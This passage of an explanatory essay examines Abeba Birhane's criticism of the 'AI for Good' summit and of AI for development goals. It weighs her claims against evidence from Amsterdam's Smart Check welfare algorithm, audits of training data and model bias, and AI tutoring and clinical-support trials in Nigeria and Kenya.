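After the summit, Birhane counted 82 main-stage speakers on the event's website. Of these, 37 came from industry, five from academia and three from civil society. She concluded in the blog post that the technology industry was defining what "good" meant.

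The count shows that people from industry had far more chances to speak than academics or campaigners did. It is weaker evidence about Big Tech, since "industry" can include small firms as well as Microsoft and Amazon. Birhane did not separate the two when she said on the podcast that about half the speakers came "from big tech, from industry". The three groups account for only 45 of the 82 speakers. The rest presumably included officials and performers, as the ITU's programme lists musicians and a dancer.

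Counting speakers doesn't show what they said or who chose the topics. The summit does not make rules, so its speakers have less direct influence than people who draft laws. Even so, industry's share of the speakers (45 per cent) was more than three times technology companies' share of the Advisory Body's members (13 per cent).

Companies have since gained a more formal role at the summit. In July 2026 a new AI for Good Global Commission met there for the first time. Its co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, with Bogdan-Martin as vice-chair, according to the ITU (2026). *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that critics of India's AI summit that year made similar complaints about corporate capture and the physical exclusion of civil society.

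### The case for including companies

The practical argument for involving companies is that they know things regulators need to know. Industry increasingly dominates the computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers behind modern AI, according to MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. Officials who wrote rules without consulting industry's researchers could easily demand a test nobody can carry out or miss a danger engineers already know about. Companies also have to put the rules into practice, and rules they ignore achieve little. The ITU says the only way forward is a "multi-stakeholder approach", in which governments, companies and others work together.

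The same concentration of knowledge worries Birhane because it makes officials dependent on the firms they regulate. One remedy is to build expertise outside those firms. In the Silicon Republic interview, she praised a Māori community in New Zealand that collected and labelled its own voice recordings, built its own speech technology and created a test for it. This shows that useful expertise exists outside large companies, although a small speech system is much easier to build than a leading general-purpose model.

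Companies can also supply information without helping to decide the rule's content. Governments already separate these roles for tobacco. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires them to protect health policy from the industry's commercial interests, and cigarette makers still have to obey the resulting laws. Compliance depends more on inspections and penalties than on whether a company helped write the rule.

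Birhane's own example of good regulation allows for some cooperation with companies. She told Goudarzi that even a toaster has to pass rigorous tests before it goes on sale, while AI faces little regulation and almost no enforcement. Manufacturers commonly help to write technical standards for appliances. These standards protect buyers because they are public and other people can check the products against them. For AI, this would mean letting companies give evidence in public while independent auditors had access to their systems and officials made the final decisions.

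### The EU's Advisory Forum

In June 2026 Birhane was elected to the AI Act Advisory Forum, as her research centre announced in *Trinity College Dublin & ADAPT’s Dr Abeba Birhane Elected* (2026). This gave her a formal role in carrying out one of the laws she had said companies were shaping. The forum's academics, civil society groups and companies give technical advice to the European Commission and to the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states. Birhane, one of three members from Ireland, said she was pleased to begin work on the "effective and timely implementation" of EU law.

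Under the AI Act, the forum can write opinions and recommendations when the Board or the Commission asks for them, and it must publish a yearly report on its activities. It cannot make rules, investigate companies or fine them. The Act also requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests among the forum's members, so companies can be members but cannot hold every seat.

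## Why does Birhane doubt that AI can advance the UN's development goals?

Birhane thinks the SDGs are mainly political problems and that AI is a poor tool for solving them. She argued this in a March 2024 talk, while she was still on the Advisory Body, and again in an essay after the February 2025 Paris AI summit, in the Geneva keynote that July, and in her February 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute. Her point about politics holds up well, but her doubts about what AI can do in complex social settings are harder to defend because studies in Nigeria and Kenya have found benefits.

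### The argument

Birhane told the AI Now Institute that ending hunger or gender violence takes political will, negotiation and the restructuring of existing systems. Her slides for a March 2024 talk, *AI For Good: Let Them Eat LLMs?*, which the UN published, quote the UN's 2023 progress report on the goals. According to the report, progress was weak on more than half of the targets and had stalled or reversed on another 30 per cent. Its remedies include social protection for everyone, more investment in health systems, free and compulsory schooling, and more teachers. The passages Birhane quoted mention technology only once, in a call for schools to embrace "digital transformation".

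She also thinks AI is poorly suited to such problems. A machine-learning system finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions, so it works best where people can measure what matters and the patterns stay stable. According to the slides, the more socially complex a problem is, the less able these systems are to capture it.

Birhane also argues that AI carries existing injustice with it. Much of the training data comes from the web, which contains stereotypes, and poorly paid workers in developing countries label the data and screen out disturbing material. In the keynote, she compared using such systems on historical and political problems to "building with rotting wood and expecting a palace".

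Finally, she argues that AI projects draw attention and money away from root causes. Her slides quote the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who said in 1985 that flooding schools with computers was more comfortable than having "to confront ugly social realities".

The point about political will shows that AI cannot achieve the goals alone, but it doesn't show that AI is useless, since a country with plenty of political will still has to teach children and diagnose patients. Birhane moves between these two claims. In the 2026 interview she said that technological tools "simply do not solve these problems". She was more careful in her Paris essay, *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, where she wrote that AI "won't often move the needle" when the real need is structural change, and that it might be a mistake to call every such project unproductive. In a footnote she set aside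 the question of whether the projects work, though a year later she urged governments to demand evidence on it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Birhane's main example of a careful attempt is Smart Check, an algorithm that Amsterdam built to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. She said in the keynote that the city "did everything right" and still had to stop.

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes what the city did differently.

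In Amsterdam, caseworkers choose which applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was supposed to make this choice instead, flagging fewer people while finding more of the applications with real errors. The city hoped to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

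Its developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. The developers left out gender, age, nationality and postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They also chose a type of model that lets people see how each fact affects the score. The consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project. A council of benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some variables, but then asked it to abandon the experiment. Only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, and the council thought an algorithm was out of proportion to the problem.

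The first tests, in 2022, showed bias against migrants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the original model:

| Share of | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Sound applications it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

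The city wanted needless investigations to fall evenly across groups, so it tried to make the model wrongly flag the same share of each. The model wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. If groups differ in how many of their applications need checking, making one of these measures equal makes others less equal. Calculation can't settle which kind of unfairness matters most, so someone has to decide.

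The developers then changed how much weight the model gave to past cases, depending on the applicants' nationality, which almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. In the summer of 2023 the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the project, which had cost roughly €535,000.

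Birhane said that the algorithm failed because it could not tackle "inherently social issues". Part of the failure has a simpler explanation in the training data. More than half of the cases in it had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people, so the model greatly overestimated the number of problems. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have reduced the number of flags. The reversed bias is harder to explain and gives Birhane's view more support.

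Smart Check is also weak evidence about AI meant to help people, because its purpose was to catch errors and fraud. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Birhane similarly told Goudarzi that most AI in social services exists to punish people, and she suggested tools to help former prisoners return to society. States use profiling widely, and Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) covers harm from it in nine countries.

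Stopping the project did not remove bias from the welfare office either. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and they went back to deciding whom to flag without AI. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes a continuing disagreement over whether careful design can ever make such systems fair or governments should avoid using AI for this purpose altogether.

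### Bias in data and models

Birhane's evidence about training data comes partly from her own audits. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared two public collections of captioned pictures from the web, LAION-400M and the larger LAION-2B-en, to see whether the bigger one contained a higher proportion of hateful text. Developers used data from this family to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

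They took 100,000 captions from each of the collections' 160 files, for a total of 3.2 million from the smaller collection and 12.8 million from the larger. A program called pysentimiento then scored each caption from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. In the smaller collection, 0.298 per cent of captions scored above 0.5 on at least one of these, compared with 0.344 per cent in the larger. The larger collection's share was 15 per cent higher, or 12 per cent higher on the most cautious reading of both margins of error. LAION's recommended filter, which examines only the pictures, left some of the hateful captions in place.

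Size may not have caused the increase, because LAION had also relaxed its test of whether captions matched their pictures, and Birhane and colleagues suspected that it had drawn on lower-quality parts of the web. The program's scores are also rough. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.902 to a partisan headline about government spending, tax rises and illegal immigrants. The audit is now mainly of historical interest, because it covers collections from 2021 and 2022. Outsiders cannot easily repeat it on newer models, because leading companies rarely disclose their training data.

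The keynote also cited a study by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They gave 12 language models texts in either African American English or standard American English, some of them in pairs with the same meaning, and asked what the speakers were like. The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy", "dirty" and "rude", matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical murder trials, chose the death penalty for them more often.

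When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the newer models gave only positive descriptions. Training with human feedback had made the models' overt descriptions more positive without removing the hidden associations. In the keynote, Birhane presented the finding as the result for a single pair of sentences, but that pair only illustrates the method, and the results come from many texts. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so the results do not cover today's leading systems, but they show why auditors of newer models should not rely on direct questions.

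### The keynote's environmental figures

Birhane includes environmental damage among AI's harms, but two of the figures in the keynote need correcting. She said the International Energy Agency conservatively estimated that data centres would need about 4.5 per cent of the world's energy. In April 2025 the agency's main projection was that they would use just under 3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030. Birhane's figure is closest to the 4.4 per cent of electricity that the agency projected for 2035 in its fastest-growth scenario. Electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so data centres' share of all energy would be much smaller.

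She also said that Microsoft, Google and Meta emit about 662 per cent more carbon dioxide than they officially report. That figure comes from a 2024 analysis by *The Guardian* and covers only emissions from 2020 to 2022 at data centres that these companies and Apple owned, not the companies' total emissions. The gap arises largely because accounting rules let companies subtract renewable energy certificates they buy, a practice critics can fairly object to.

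### Evidence from Nigeria and Kenya

In the 2026 interview, Birhane asked whether there was any sound empirical evidence for AI's social benefits. Such evidence is scarce. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) found that many "AI for good" projects have vague aims and that their effects are rarely evaluated. Two of the better studies come from African schools and clinics.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for the World Bank in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. A lottery decided which pupils who volunteered could attend two 90-minute after-school sessions a week for six weeks in 2024. The pupils practised English in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot based on GPT-4, while teachers supplied opening prompts and kept them on task.

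Pupils who won a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile. The gain in English alone was 0.24. They also scored 0.21 higher on the school's ordinary English exam, which covered much more than the sessions had.

De Simone and colleagues equate the overall gain, 0.31 standard deviations, to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. This comparison reflects how little pupils learn in a normal year as well as how much the sessions helped. The World Bank estimates that a school year in low- and middle-income countries adds only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations to literacy, according to *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, and dividing 0.31 by those numbers gives roughly 1.5 to 2.

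The trial also has serious limits. Pupils who lost the lottery received no extra lessons, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the chatbot and how much from up to 18 hours of supervised study. Half of those pupils missed the final test, as did 36 per cent of the winners, although the effect stayed positive after a statistical correction for the absences. Without the largest school, the effect falls to 0.16 and is only weakly significant. According to the World Bank's *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025), its analysts checked the calculations, but this does not remove the limits of the design. Other studies are mixed. De Simone and colleagues cite a gain of 0.36 from a mathematics tutor in Ghana, and research in Türkiye where pupils who relied too heavily on a chatbot could end up learning less.

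*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, run by the company Penda Health. About half of the clinicians had a tool called AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes as they worked. It showed a green light if it found no problems and a yellow one for advice. A red warning appeared for serious problems, and the clinician had to acknowledge it before continuing.

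Independent doctors then reviewed the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits. Of these clinicians' patients, 3.8 per cent later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, but that difference could be due to chance, so the study did not establish that the tool improved patients' health. Some of the drop in errors may reflect fuller notes, since the doctors judged care from the written records. OpenAI employees co-wrote the study.

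Before Penda used language models, it had a simpler system of fixed reminders. Together with other improvements, this system helped raise compliance with clinical guidelines from 40 per cent to over 90 per cent within a year. The reminders covered only some common conditions, but their results are a reason to compare AI with simpler tools rather than with doing nothing.

### How far the results answer Birhane

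These results weaken Birhane's claim about complexity. Schools and clinics are complicated social settings, and general-purpose models with flawed training data appear to have helped in both. The models were used for narrow tasks, such as practising a grammar topic with students or spotting a missing test, while teachers and clinicians remained in charge. A model can help someone learn English without capturing the causes of poor schooling.

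Neither study refutes her argument about political will. The World Bank team could choose only schools with computer labs, and power cuts and internet failures disrupted the sessions. Penda had kept electronic records since 2017. Somebody had to pay for staff, electricity and equipment before AI could help. In Nigeria, pupils from better-off families and those with better marks also gained more, so a wider programme could leave poor pupils further behind even as it helped them. Neither study measured the harm to data workers or the environment.

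The claim that AI diverts resources is harder to judge, because it depends on what people would otherwise have done with the money. An Amsterdam councillor, Elisabeth IJmker, suggested that the city could have hired staff to meet people in person instead of building Smart Check. Yet the whole project cost about €15 for each of the city's 35,000 welfare recipients, too little to change their lives. De Simone and colleagues calculated that their programme was among the most cost-effective in education, but this depends on the same disputed gain. Birhane's claim may be more convincing about political attention than about money, but her four texts offer little evidence on either.

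### What Birhane would do instead

Birhane would drop the phrase "AI for good" and support small projects that communities build and own. In the 2024 slides, she set the condition that indigenous peoples control such systems and build them on their own knowledge and needs. One example is the Māori speech technology she praised to Silicon Republic. She said its purpose was to recover a language that colonial rule had forced the speakers' grandparents to abandon.

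Community ownership takes a lot of work, because someone has to find engineers and maintain the system. It is also not feasible for models as large as GPT-4, which both the Nigerian tutoring and the Kenyan tool relied on. Penda offers a partial compromise. Its staff adapted the tool to Kenyan guidelines and designed it so they could switch to another company's model, but they still depend on a supplier.

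Birhane also wants independent audits whose findings have consequences. Outsiders can examine a system without seeing private records, as Lighthouse Reports did with Smart Check. Its reporters sent their tests to the city, whose staff ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. This took eight months and required trust, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own results. Money also limits audits. Birhane and colleagues could afford to check only a sample of the larger LAION collection, which alone takes up 6.2 terabytes.

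Audits have sometimes changed products. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that Twitter published the algorithm that cropped users' pictures and invited outsiders to search it for bias. But an audit can also make a bad system look good, which is called "audit-washing". Birhane and colleagues warned of this in a 2024 review, which *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) summarises. Züger and colleagues propose audits that cover more than whether a system works. Their auditors interview staff about why their project needs AI and whom it affects, then rate the answers for public debate. The method does not check whether the project obeys the law.

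Public registers of government AI would cost less. Officials use them to describe each system's purpose, data and safeguards, so residents and journalists know what to ask about. But a register is reliable only if officials update it properly. Smart Check's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, correctly lists the system as out of use. After a change in September 2025, however, the entry still contained the claims that the model treated groups more equally and chose cases better than staff did, with no results from the pilot that had contradicted both.

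Her last demand is that governments see evidence before they adopt AI. A government would run a trial against the best existing alternative, publish the results and stop if the system failed. Amsterdam did much of this, and it avoided putting a faulty model into permanent use. But when a tool works, waiting delays its benefits. Korom and colleagues estimated that AI Consult could prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. Models also change so fast that a trial's results may describe an old version by the time they appear.

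Birhane's greatest worry is that AI might slowly make the rich more powerful. She told the AI Now Institute that she suspected this might happen alongside "surface-level improvements", and that it would take time before people saw how much had changed. A six-week trial could not confirm or refute her suspicion, so governments would have to keep measuring who gains and who loses for years after adopting a system.
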